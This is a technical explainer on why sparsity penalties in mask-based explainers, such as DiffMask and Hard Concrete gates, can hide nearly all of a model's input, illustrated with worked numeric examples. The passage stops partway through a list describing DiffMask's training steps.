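# Why sparsity penalties can make mask-based explainers hide almost all of the input

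## What is a mask-based explainer, and why does it penalise the tokens it keeps?

A mask-based explainer is a method for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on for a prediction. In text, those parts are tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a model splits its input into. The explainer hides some of the tokens, runs the model on the rest, and looks for a small selection that still yields roughly the original output. The tokens it leaves visible form the rationale, which a user reads as the basis of the prediction. The technique also works on images, with pixels in place of tokens, and on DNA sequences.

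This example uses a hypothetical film review of 17 tokens, counting punctuation, and a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The probabilities are also hypothetical.

| What the classifier receives | Tokens kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The plot drags in places, but the acting is superb and the ending is wonderful. | 17 | 0.97 |
| acting is superb … ending is wonderful | 6 | 0.94 |
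| the | 1 | 0.55 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.52 |

The six-token version is a reasonable rationale because the output barely changes and a reader can see why the review counts as positive. The version that keeps only "the" explains nothing, yet explainers sometimes return rationales like it. Such a rationale has collapsed if the explainer's training objective produced it and the model actually relies on more tokens. But a one-token rationale can be correct, for example if a classifier responds only to the word "superb".

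### From erasure to a learned mask

Mask-based explainers are based on erasure, which treats a set of tokens as irrelevant if the model's output stays the same without them. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) write in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that erasure is attractive because it optimises a well-defined objective, while most other ways of scoring inputs rest on heuristic rules.

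The search is difficult because each token can be in or out, which gives a text of n tokens 2ⁿ possible masks. The 17-token review has 131,072, which a computer can try one by one. But the film reviews in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, average 774 tokens, and a review of that length has about 10²³³ masks. Shortcuts such as removing one token at a time and recording the change can mislead. If "superb" and "wonderful" would each be enough for a positive verdict, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

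A learned mask replaces the search with optimisation. Each token i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the token and 0 hides it, and the model receives a blend:

x̃ᵢ = mᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · b

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and b is the replacement value. Because the blend changes smoothly with mᵢ, gradient descent can adjust all the mask values together in small steps that lower a loss.

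The choice of b matters because "hidden" only means "replaced by b". De Cao and colleagues learn b during training, arguing that multiplying by zero assumes a zero vector carries no information. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use padding tokens, which fill texts out to equal length and which a model learns to treat as uninformative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the reference point (here, b) among the assumptions that studies should report, since an attribution has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

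### The objective and its two trivial solutions

In general form, the explainer looks for the mask m that minimises

D( f(x), f(x̃) ) + λ · Ω(m)

The fidelity term D measures how far the output on the masked input, f(x̃), is from the output on the full input, f(x). The sparsity penalty Ω grows with the amount of input kept, and the weight λ sets how much Ω counts relative to D. The simplest Ω is the L0 penalty, the number of nonzero mask entries.

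The film review shows what the weight does. Let D be the absolute change in the probability of "positive", and let Ω count the tokens kept. The four versions of the review then cost:

| Tokens kept | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 8.50 |
| the six-token rationale | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.03 |
| "the" | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With no penalty, no mask can beat keeping every token, because the full input reproduces the original output exactly. At a penalty of 0.01 per token, the six-token rationale has the lowest loss of the four masks. At 0.5, the blank input has the lowest loss of all 131,072 possible masks, because its loss is 0.45 and any mask that keeps a token has a loss of at least 0.5.

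Researchers introduced the penalty to stop explainers from keeping everything. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out that nothing else prevents a word selector from taking the whole text, which would leave an ordinary text classifier. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, argue that a method that extracts the whole input is meaningless as an explainer, so it must have a length limit or a component that induces sparsity. But the penalty creates the opposite risk, that the mask keeps almost nothing. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes an objective of this type, in which the penalty pushes the masked input towards carrying no information and the loss on the output pushes it back. Which effect is stronger depends on λ and on how much the output changes when the tokens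 are removed.

L0 jumps when a mask entry reaches zero and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Many methods therefore use the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute mask values. The two penalties are equal when every entry is zero or one, but on the mask (1, 0.5, 0.01, 0), L0 is 3 and L1 is 1.51. De Cao and colleagues, like Bastings and colleagues, keep L0 by making the mask entries random and penalising the expected number of nonzero entries, which varies smoothly.

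A token with a mask value of 0.01 adds little to the L1 penalty but still reaches the model. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained an explainer for a model that assigns DNA sequences to taxonomic groups, and penalised the average mask value. With graded masks, the model's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 98.39% for superkingdom, the broadest level, against 99.05% on unmasked sequences. When they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, it fell to 76.42%, and balanced accuracy for genus fell from 69.88% to 40.86%. This suggests that tokens with values below one half had been supplying information the model could use, although rounding also raises values above one half to 1, which may account for some of the loss.

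### Frozen models and jointly trained ones

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced learned rationales for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They jointly trained a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts from only those words. Their loss is the sum of the squared error against the true rating, a penalty for each selected word, and a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. On beer reviews, the generator selected 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, and 96.3% of those words were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimised image masks for an already trained classifier, with an L1 penalty. De Cao and colleagues then applied L0 masks to frozen language models, using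 a small network that predicts from the model's hidden states which tokens are unnecessary.

Fong and Vedaldi described two versions of their problem. In the preservation game, which has the same form as the objective above, the mask keeps the smallest part of the image that maintains the class score, so the penalty applies to what stays visible. In the deletion game, the mask removes the smallest part whose loss destroys the score, so the penalty applies to what is removed. Too strong a penalty empties the explanation in both games, but the model receives a blank input only in the preservation game.

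The methods of Fong and Vedaldi and of De Cao and colleagues are post hoc explainers, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) defines as methods that aim to explain a model already trained and fixed. Lei and colleagues' system is a jointly trained rationaliser, so there is no earlier model to explain. Its fidelity term compares the prediction with the true label because there is no output from the full input to compare it with.

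*RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for models that reason over graphs, explains why the model's weights are frozen. If training could also change the weights, the model could learn to rely on parts of the input even where their mask values are low, and the mask would then describe newly learned dependencies. Freezing also affects how to interpret a nearly empty rationale. A jointly trained predictor can adjust to receiving almost no input, for instance by learning which label is more common. A frozen model cannot adjust, so its output on a nearly blank input is a by-product of training on ordinary inputs. An experiment on one kind of system is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

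Post hoc explainers also differ in how they produce a mask. Some optimise a new mask for each input. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, ran 300 steps of gradient descent per image. Others, called amortised explainers, are networks trained once on a dataset to predict a mask for each new input in a single pass. Berman and colleagues trained theirs on 239,391 sequences for 38 epochs (passes through the data), each taking about 20 minutes. Per-input optimisation can produce a collapsed mask for one review and a good one for the next. An amortised explainer uses the same weights for every input, so a badly chosen λ can blank out a whole dataset.

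| Method | Explained model | Source of the mask | Fidelity is measured against | Penalty on what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | trained jointly | selector trained over a dataset | true label | number of words, plus switches |
| Bastings and colleagues | trained jointly | selector trained over a dataset | true label | expected L0, plus switches |
| Fong and Vedaldi, preservation game | frozen | optimised per image | score of the target class | L1 |
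| De Cao and colleagues | frozen | amortised, with a per-input variant | full-input output | L0 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | frozen | optimised per input | score of the chosen class | squared mean of the mask |
| Berman and colleagues | frozen | amortised | true label | mean of the mask, plus limits on its size |

### What makes a rationale a good one

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness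 by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. So in the film review, the plausibility of "acting is superb" is not evidence that the model relied on it.

Correctness here means agreement with the tokens known to determine the output. For most real models nobody knows those tokens, so a test has to create cases where they are known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) does this by modifying datasets to induce a ground truth. Other papers use the term differently. *EXCODER* (2026), which takes its criteria from the twelve explanation qualities in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), uses "correctness" for what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Camburu also shows that a single prediction often has several ground-truth explanations in terms of input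 features. In the review, for example, either clause of praise might be enough by itself to explain the prediction.

Without a ground truth, researchers fall back on erasure scores. DeYoung and colleagues define two. Write p(·) for the probability the model gives to the class it predicted on the full input x, and r for the rationale:

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

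A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that it nearly restores the prediction on its own, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing it weakens the prediction. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the rationale was removed. The six-token rationale has a sufficiency of 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03. If the review without those six tokens scored 0.12, its comprehensiveness would be 0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85. The single-token rationale "the" has a sufficiency of 0.42, and its comprehensiveness is close to zero if deleting it barely changes the prediction. Some papers, such as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the difference for sufficiency, so that higher is better.

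Good erasure scores do not prove that an explanation is faithful. De Cao and colleagues built a toy task in which a model reads a sequence of digits and decides whether, for example, 8s outnumber 1s. The model was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. Yet an exact erasure search always found one digit that was enough to preserve the answer, and discarded the rest. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The model may have used a token even if the token can be removed without changing the answer. A rationale can therefore be far too short even when the search is perfect and the output is unchanged, and adjusting λ does not fix this. *ERASER* calls how to measure faithfulness an open question, and a thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still does, noting that different proxies can lead to different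 conclusions across tasks and models.

Papers use "degeneration" for different failures. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses it for a selector that signals the label through its choice of tokens, by position or punctuation, which this report calls trivial-pattern encoding. Guerreiro and Martins use it for models that extract empty rationales, and this report is about rationales that are empty or nearly empty. The word alone does not always tell a reader which failure occurred. DeYoung and colleagues mark two runs of Lei and colleagues' method as having "degenerated". On one of the two datasets, a set of commonsense questions, overlap with human rationales was 0.000, compared with 0.331 when the method trained on human rationales, while accuracy was almost the same (0.476 compared with 0.477). An overlap of zero could mean that the method selected no tokens or that it selected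 the wrong ones.

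## Why can a length penalty make hiding everything the best solution?

A length penalty increases the loss for every token that stays visible. Showing tokens can reduce the fidelity term, which measures divergence, but only as far as zero. If every selection of tokens adds more to the penalty than it removes from the fidelity term, the blank mask has the lowest loss, and an optimiser that returns it has solved the stated problem correctly. In other cases, a better rationale exists but the optimiser fails to find it. The rationale collapses either way, but reducing the penalty weight is a dependable fix only in the first case.

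### The survival rule

Let S be the set of tokens that the explainer keeps, |S| their number, D(S) the divergence between the model's output on those tokens and its output on the full input, and w the price of keeping one token. The loss is

L(S) = D(S) + w · |S|

When the penalty Ω counts tokens, w equals λ. Hiding token i saves w and changes the fidelity term from D(S) to D(S without i). The token therefore survives only if

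D(S without i) − D(S) > w

A token is worth keeping only if keeping it lowers the fidelity term by more than w. This reduction is the token's gain, and it depends on what else is visible. In the film review, "wonderful" may have almost no gain while "superb" is visible but a large gain once "superb" is hidden.

The same comparison applies to a set of tokens S, which beats the blank mask only if D(blank) − D(S) is greater than w · |S|. An optimal rationale therefore can't be longer than D(blank) / w tokens. In the film review, D(blank) was 0.45. At w = 0.01 the limit is 45 tokens, more than the 17 in the review, and at w = 0.5 it is 0.9 of a token, so the best mask keeps none. The blank mask becomes the best when w reaches the highest average reduction in D per token that any selection achieves.

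The ceiling also falls with D(blank), which depends on the replacement value. De Cao and colleagues ran a version of their method that masks a model's hidden states, optimising both the masks and the replacement vectors on a single sentence. The optimiser hid every state at every layer, which they attribute to the replacement vectors being tailored to that sentence. If such vectors reproduce the original output by themselves, D(blank) is close to zero, so revealing a state can barely reduce D, however small w is.

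### Three constructed examples

The divergences in these three examples are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

In **Example 1**, only one token affects the divergence, which is 0.60 with everything hidden and 0.05 with that token visible. The best mask shows the token as long as the penalty w for showing it is below 0.55, the difference between the two.

In **Example 2**, the evidence is spread evenly over 20 tokens. The blank divergence is again 0.60, but each visible token cuts it by only 0.03. With k of them visible, the loss is 0.60 + (w − 0.03) · k. This is a straight line in k, so the loss is lowest at k = 0 or k = 20. The best mask keeps all 20 tokens when w is below 0.03 and none when w is above it.

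| Price per token, w | Example 1: keep the cue | Example 1: blank | Example 2: keep all 20 | Example 2: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 11.00 | 0.60 |

With a shared w of 0.05, the explainer therefore explains the first input properly but hides all of the second, because the model relied on more tokens there. For the second input, no value of w makes a five-token rationale the single best answer. If a few tokens gave large gains and many gave small ones, raising w would shorten the rationale gradually, removing the weakest tokens first.

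Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the general reason for such jumps. On a plot of the best achievable fidelity against the amount kept, a fixed penalty weight can reach only the points that lie on the curve's convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve. Their simplest example is minimising cos(x) + c · sin(x) for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1, and no c gives a solution in between.

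Trained networks show similar jumps. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) pruned an image classifier with an L0 penalty. The network kept more than 80% of its parts across several orders of magnitude of the penalty's weight, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. The network was still training as they pruned it, so the size of the drop does not carry over to tokens and frozen models. De Cao and colleagues adopted the same gates and form of penalty for tokens.

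Ramirez and colleagues argue that a weight that suits one problem rarely suits another, because its effect depends on the scale and shape of both terms. For an explainer, every input is effectively a new problem. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a new mask generator for each image against a frozen classifier and reports the weights used for five images. The weight on mask area ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. Some of that spread only reflects rescaling of the whole objective, since the weight on preserving the label changed too, but the ratio of the two weights still ranges from about 1.1 to 3.75. An amortised explainer uses one weight for the whole dataset, so it cannot adjust the weight for each image.

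**Example 3, interaction.** The input is "not good", which the model classifies as negative. "Good" by itself moves the output towards positive, further from the original than a blank input does. With w = 0.1 the losses are:

| Visible | Divergence | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "not good" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

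Keeping both words is clearly best. But starting from the blank mask, adding "not" raises the loss to 0.70 and adding "good" raises it to 1.00, so a search that changes one word at a time stops at the blank mask, a local minimum. A smaller w does not fix this, because adding "not" alone brings no gain, so any positive penalty for keeping it raises the loss.

The example also shows that checking tokens one at a time can miss a better mask. When both words are visible, "not" has a gain of 0.85 and "good" has a gain of 0.55, so both pass the survival rule for any w below 0.55. But showing both words gains only 0.55 over the blank mask, or 0.275 per word. When w is between 0.275 and 0.55, each word survives as long as the other is visible, even though the blank mask has a lower loss.

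### Hard Concrete gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed the random mask entries that De Cao and colleagues use, originally as gates for pruning network weights. Bastings and colleagues use a close relative. Each gate has a learnable number, log α, and a high log α makes the gate likely to be open. One draw of the gate takes three steps:

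1. Sample. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The temperature β sets how strongly s gathers near the two ends.
2. Stretch. Rescale s from the range (0, 1) to a wider range (γ, ζ), usually (−0.1, 1.1).
3. Clip. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. The result is the mask value z.

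For log α = −1 and β = 2/3, three draws give:

| u | s | After stretching | Mask value z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1 |

The stretch lets some draws of s equal exactly 0, which hides the token completely, while draws between 0 and 1 still vary smoothly with log α. Without the stretch, s could get close to 0 but never equal 0, so the model would always receive a little of every token.

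The penalty needs the probability that a gate is open, meaning that z is above zero, and this has a closed form. *DPMA* (2026), which uses the gates to compress language models, derives it step by step. With the usual range, the stretched value is positive when s is above 1/12, which happens when the number inside the sigmoid is above −log 11, or about −2.4. Only the term log u − log(1 − u) is random, so the gate opens whenever that noise clears a fixed bar, and a larger log α lowers the bar. The noise follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is itself a sigmoid. This gives

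P(open) = sigmoid(log α − β · log(−γ / ζ))

which for the usual settings is sigmoid(log α + 1.6). The expected L0 penalty is w times the sum of these probabilities, and gradient descent can lower it directly without sampling.

### Why a closed gate rarely reopens

Unlike the penalty's gradient, the fidelity gradient must pass back through the clip to reach log α. Bastings and colleagues write out this gradient for their version as a product of derivatives. The clip's derivative is 1 between the limits and 0 outside them, so the whole product is zero outside the limits. When a draw sets a gate to 0, the fidelity term therefore has no influence on that gate at that step, even if the hidden token matters most.

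The penalty bypasses the clip because it uses the closed-form probability. Its gradient is w · P(open) · (1 − P(open)), which is always positive, so every step pushes log α down. With the usual settings the two compare as follows:

| log α | Chance that the gate is open | Draws that can pass a fidelity gradient | Penalty gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 19% | 0.01 w |
| 0 | 83% | 66% | 0.14 w |
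| −1.6 | 50% | 46% | 0.25 w |
| −3 | 20% | 19% | 0.16 w |
| −5 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.03 w |
| −7 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.004 w |

If a gate has log α = −7, an explainer that runs 300 steps on an input and draws one mask per step would get a fidelity gradient for that gate on about one step. On the other steps, only the penalty acts on the gate.

Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes the gradients sparse, but they expect little harm because the rectified linear units in most neural networks also have a flat region. They add that the noise smooths the gate on average, so learning can succeed even when a typical draw falls outside the limits. That is true on average, since both gradients fade at a similar rate as a gate closes, and a token with a large gain of its own would reopen its gate given enough draws. However, they were pruning networks, where losing something useful does less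 harm than it does in an explainer. Training can adapt the remaining weights to compensate for a lost unit, but a frozen model can't compensate for a hidden token.

Interactions make reopening much less likely. Suppose both gates in "not good" have log α = −5. The benefit of showing both words appears only when both gates open in the same draw, which happens about once in 960 draws. In the far more common draws where only "good" opens, the fidelity term pushes its gate shut again. An amortised explainer has some protection because one network sets the gates for every review, so other reviews in which "not" is still visible can raise its gate here too.

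Some methods are designed to let gradients through a closed gate. Suhail and colleagues round their masks to 0 or 1 but ignore the rounding when computing gradients. With this technique, called the straight-through estimator, a hidden pixel still receives a gradient from the fidelity term. Louizos and colleagues rejected it for their own purpose because its gradients are biased.

### Learning from whole masks with REINFORCE

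The older alternative is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Lei and colleagues used to train their word selector. It draws a mask of only zeros and ones, computes the loss, and makes the choices in that mask more likely if the loss was low and less likely if it was high. It doesn't need a derivative through the mask, so clipping can't block the training signal. Its weakness is that it uses a single number to score all the choices at once.

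Example 2 shows how noisy this is. Suppose each of the 20 gates is open half the time. One token changes the divergence by 0.03, while random variation in the other 19 gives it a standard deviation of about 0.065. It takes roughly 76 draws for the token's effect to reach twice its standard error. Until then, a useful token often loses probability because it happened to appear in bad masks. Subtracting a running average of the loss removes part of the noise, but not the variation from the other tokens in the same mask.

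De Cao and colleagues compared Hard Concrete gates with REINFORCE, using a running average for the latter, on a small frozen sentiment classifier. They limited sentences to 25 words so that an exhaustive search could find the true optimum, and they optimised a separate mask for each sentence. At similar sparsity, the gates reached an optimal mask for 33% of sentences and REINFORCE for 9%. The F1 scores for agreement with the optimal tokens were 81 and 74, respectively. The gates were clearly better, but they still missed the optimum for two-thirds of the sentences, even though the sentences were short and each mask had to fit only one.

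Bastings and colleagues also found that relaxed gates did better with joint training. On five-way sentiment classification with about 40% of the text selected, their relaxed-gate model scored 45.8% on the test set, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a classifier that read all the text. But noise can push a selector toward selecting too much as well as too little. When they tried to adjust the REINFORCE model's penalty weight automatically during training, the model became unstable and in some runs selected every word.

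### Summing or averaging the penalty

If the penalty is the sum of the mask values, each token kept adds λ to the loss, however long the text is. At λ = 0.01, keeping a tenth of the tokens adds about 0.02 for a 17-token review and 0.77 for a 774-token review. The fidelity term does not grow in proportion, because a change in probability cannot exceed 1. Long texts with spread-out evidence are therefore the first to be hidden entirely. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, call it "non-trivial" to keep a summed penalty from outweighing the task loss in jointly trained systems.

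Averaging divides the per-token penalty by the text's length, so w = λ / n. With λ = 0.17, the penalty per token is 0.01 in the 17-token review, 0.0002 in the long one, and 0.06 in a three-word text. Rationales may therefore be too long for long texts and empty for very short ones. The choice between summing and averaging matters less when all inputs are the same size. *TEFM* (2026), which explains predictions from structured records, sums the mask over a fixed set of features, so averaging would only rescale λ. It then keeps a preset share of the highest-scoring features, typically 5% to 30%, so the penalty affects the ranking while the preset share determines the length.

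*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) penalises mostly the square of the mask's average. Under a squared penalty, the increase from revealing one more token is proportional to how much is already visible, so it shrinks towards zero as the mask empties. If 1.2 · (k / 20)² replaces the flat penalty in Example 2, the loss is 0.60 for a blank mask, 1.20 for all 20 tokens, and 0.525 for the best mask, which keeps five. No flat penalty could single out that mask. The five tokens are still an arbitrary choice from 20 equal ones and leave a divergence of 0.45, so the squared penalty replaces an empty rationale with a visibly incomplete one.

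The same system makes a separate mask for each class and sets the weight on the squared term to 0.2 for the correct class and 0.05 for the others. According to the paper, a weaker penalty is enough for a wrong class because nothing in training forces words to stay visible for it. The survival rule also implies that the penalty must be small where the possible gains are small.

### L0 or L1

An L0 penalty falls only when a mask entry reaches zero, while an L1 penalty falls whenever an entry shrinks. If "superb" affects the model's output almost as much at a mask value of 0.2 as at full strength, the explainer can keep the word under L1 and incur only a fifth of the penalty.

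The explainer can dim the whole input evenly, which lowers an L1 penalty without selecting anything. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, observe that L1 "can often be satisfied by uniformly dimming the image", and they use a different penalty for this reason. Their penalty fits a curve to the distribution of mask values in each image and compares it with a target that has most of its mass near 0 and 1 and an average of 0.29. A mask that dims evenly matches that target badly. Their classifier trains together with the mask, so it can learn to classify dim images. A frozen model cannot learn this, but it may still work on dimmed inputs, for example if its first layer rescales every input vector to a standard size.

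During pruning, the surrounding weights can also grow to cancel the shrinkage from an L1 penalty, as *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) describes. A frozen model's weights are fixed, so they cannot do this.

A mask that dims every token can be mistaken for a collapsed mask, which hides them all. If every token has a mask value of 0.05, the text looks almost blank to a reader and rounding the mask produces an empty rationale, but the model still received a trace of every word. The drop in accuracy that Berman and colleagues saw after rounding their DNA masks fits this pattern.

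Several methods therefore add a term that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. *RAW-Explainer* penalises the entropy of the mask, and Suhail and colleagues penalise m − m², which is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest when m is one half. Such a term can make a faint mask fainter. Below one half, m − m² falls as m falls, so penalising it pushes m towards zero. If the mask has already dimmed the whole input to 0.05, the term pushes it further towards blank and makes recovery harder.

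Removing the penalty can cause the opposite failure, where the mask keeps too much. Suhail and colleagues removed parts of their objective to test their effect on the mask. With only the terms that match the classifier's activations and outputs, the mask kept nearly the entire image. When they removed only the area term, an L1 penalty on the mask, it kept the whole object, much like a segmentation mask. With a strong area weight, one explanation kept about 5% of the pixels. They show these effects on a handful of images and give no averages, but the direction matches the survival rule, under which any pixel with a positive gain stays when there is no penalty.

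### Temperature and starting values

A low temperature makes the gates nearly binary, so the masks used in training are closer to the rationale the reader will see. It also means that fewer draws land between the limits, where they carry a gradient. At log α = 0 with the usual range, 66% of draws land there when β = 2/3, and 24% do when β = 0.2. The gradients in those draws are larger, so the training signal becomes rarer and more erratic but doesn't disappear.

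*BFHD* (2026), which uses Hard Concrete gates to select which clinical measurements a model can recover, has much more extreme settings, with β = 1/8 and a range of −1 to 2. By the same formula, only about 4% of draws at log α = 0 pass a fidelity gradient. The paper reports that the gates needed a higher learning rate than the rest of the network, and that a single rate made the gating unstable or damaged the network's predictions. Training starts with a drop rate of 0.65, so most gates are initially closed.

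Explainers usually do better when their gates start mostly open. De Cao and colleagues start their gates with a high chance of being open and call this fundamental for good convergence, since an untrained explainer has not yet learned what to hide. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) starts its pruning gates with a drop rate of 0.01, which leaves the network almost complete.

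Example 3 shows what an open start achieves. Treat each gate as simply open or closed, with probability p for "not" and q for "good". The expected loss is

0.60 + 0.30 q − 0.85 p q + w (p + q)

Raising p lowers the loss only if 0.85 q is greater than w, and raising q lowers it only if 0.85 p is greater than 0.30 + w. At w = 0.1, these conditions require "good" to be open more than 12% of the time and "not" more than 47%. With the same objective, gradient descent opens both fully and finds the correct rationale if they start at 90%, but closes both if they start at 10%.

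Starting with an open mask does not help in Example 2 at w = 0.05, because the blank mask is the true optimum there. Starting far from it only makes the optimizer take longer to reach it.

### Raising the penalty gradually

A penalty schedule starts w near zero and increases it during training, so that the fidelity term can identify useful tokens before the penalty becomes significant. In Example 3, the result therefore depends on the path training takes. If both words are open when w begins to rise, they stay open until w reaches 0.55, even though the blank mask has the lower loss once w passes 0.275. A schedule does little to make up for gates that start closed, because with both probabilities at 10%, the fidelity term pushes "good" towards closed even without a penalty. A schedule also cannot change which mask is best at the final weight, so in Example 2 the blank mask is optimal at the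 end of any schedule that finishes above 0.03.

The weight can also change automatically during training. In the method that Ramirez and colleagues recommend for hard requirements, it typically starts at zero, rises while the solution breaks a stated limit, and falls once the solution is comfortably within it. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues used this method for pruning, they found that the weight accumulated during the violation was still large after the network met the limit, which made the network sparser than necessary. They therefore reset the weight to zero as soon as the network meets the limit. For token masks, such an overshoot could be harmful because the gates that close during it then receive few fidelity gradients.

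Ruggeri and Signorelli object to the weighted sum. With equal weights, a task loss of 0 and a penalty of 1 give the same total as 0.5 of each, though the two solutions are very different. They replaced the sum with a score that puts accuracy first and sparsity second, once accuracy is stable. They searched for good selectors with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, and kept each candidate selector fixed while a new predictor trained on its selections. On short social media posts labelled as hateful or not, the system kept 0.75 tokens per post on average. Its overlap with human rationales was higher than that of four competitors (an F1 score of 42.6 against at most 36.2), and its classification score was slightly lower (69.7 against 70.4 to 73.9). It learned to select nothing for posts that were not hateful. The survival rule may explain this. If the predictor classifies an empty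 input as harmless, a harmless post has no divergence to reduce, so keeping any token only adds to the penalty.

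## Does requiring fidelity first prevent collapse?

Requiring the masked input to reproduce the model's output rules out a collapsed rationale only if the requirement is strict and applies to each input separately. DiffMask, the explainer that De Cao and colleagues built for language models, puts fidelity first, but it allows large changes in the output and enforces its limit only on average. It did not hide everything in their main experiments, but a variant that they fitted to one sentence at a time hid everything despite having the same fidelity requirement.

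DiffMask replaces the weighted sum with a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of tokens kept, subject to D ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest divergence allowed. In a weighted sum, the blank mask can score best if its low length penalty outweighs its divergence. Under a constraint, a mask with a divergence above ε is invalid, however short it is.

Requiring fidelity first helps with Example 2, where a fixed penalty could only select all 20 tokens or none. With ε = 0.1, the shortest valid rationale keeps 17 tokens.

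### How DiffMask builds a mask

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT turns each token into an embedding and then updates that vector in a stack of layers. The updated vectors are its hidden states. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, so each token has 13 vectors, counting its embedding. DiffMask processes a token in five steps:

1. At each of the 13 levels, a small network called a probe reads the token's embedding and its hidden state at that level.
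2. The probe sets the log α of a Hard Concrete gate, and a draw from the gate gives a vote between 0 and 1.
3. DiffMask multiplies the votes to get the token's mask value.
4. It blends the token's embedding with a replacement vector, which it learns together with the probes and uses for the whole dataset.
5. The frozen model runs on the blended input, and DiffMask compares the output with the original one.

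Multiplying only the votes up to a chosen layer gives a mask based on what the model has computed by that layer. Later votes can lower a mask value but not raise it, so a user can see the layer at which a token becomes dispensable.

The multiplication also compounds small chances of masking a token. If 13 independent votes each keep a token with probability 0.95, the token is kept overall with probability 0.95¹³, or about 0.51.

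| Chance that each vote keeps the token | Chance that all 13 do |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 |

Starting with open gates matters more here than with one gate per token, because a single vote of exactly 0 hides the token whatever the other 12 votes are. It also removes the fidelity gradient for those 12 votes, since each vote's gradient is proportional to the product of all the others.

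### How the multiplier enforces the limit

Gradient descent cannot handle a hard limit directly, so DiffMask uses a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the amount by which the divergence exceeds the limit. The papers write it as λ, but μ avoids confusion with the sparsity weight used so far. The training objective is

|S| + μ · (D − ε), with μ ≥ 0

Training lowers this expression by changing the probes and the replacement vector, and raises it by changing μ. Because μ multiplies the fidelity term, increasing it favours keeping tokens, which is the opposite of the effect of increasing λ. Dividing the expression by μ gives D + |S| / μ, apart from a constant, so at any moment DiffMask is solving the old penalised problem with a penalty of w = 1/μ per token. Unlike in the old problem, this penalty changes during training.

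One round of training has four steps:

1. Draw masks for a batch of inputs, run the frozen model and measure the average divergence D.
2. Adjust the probes and the replacement vector to lower |S| + μ · D.
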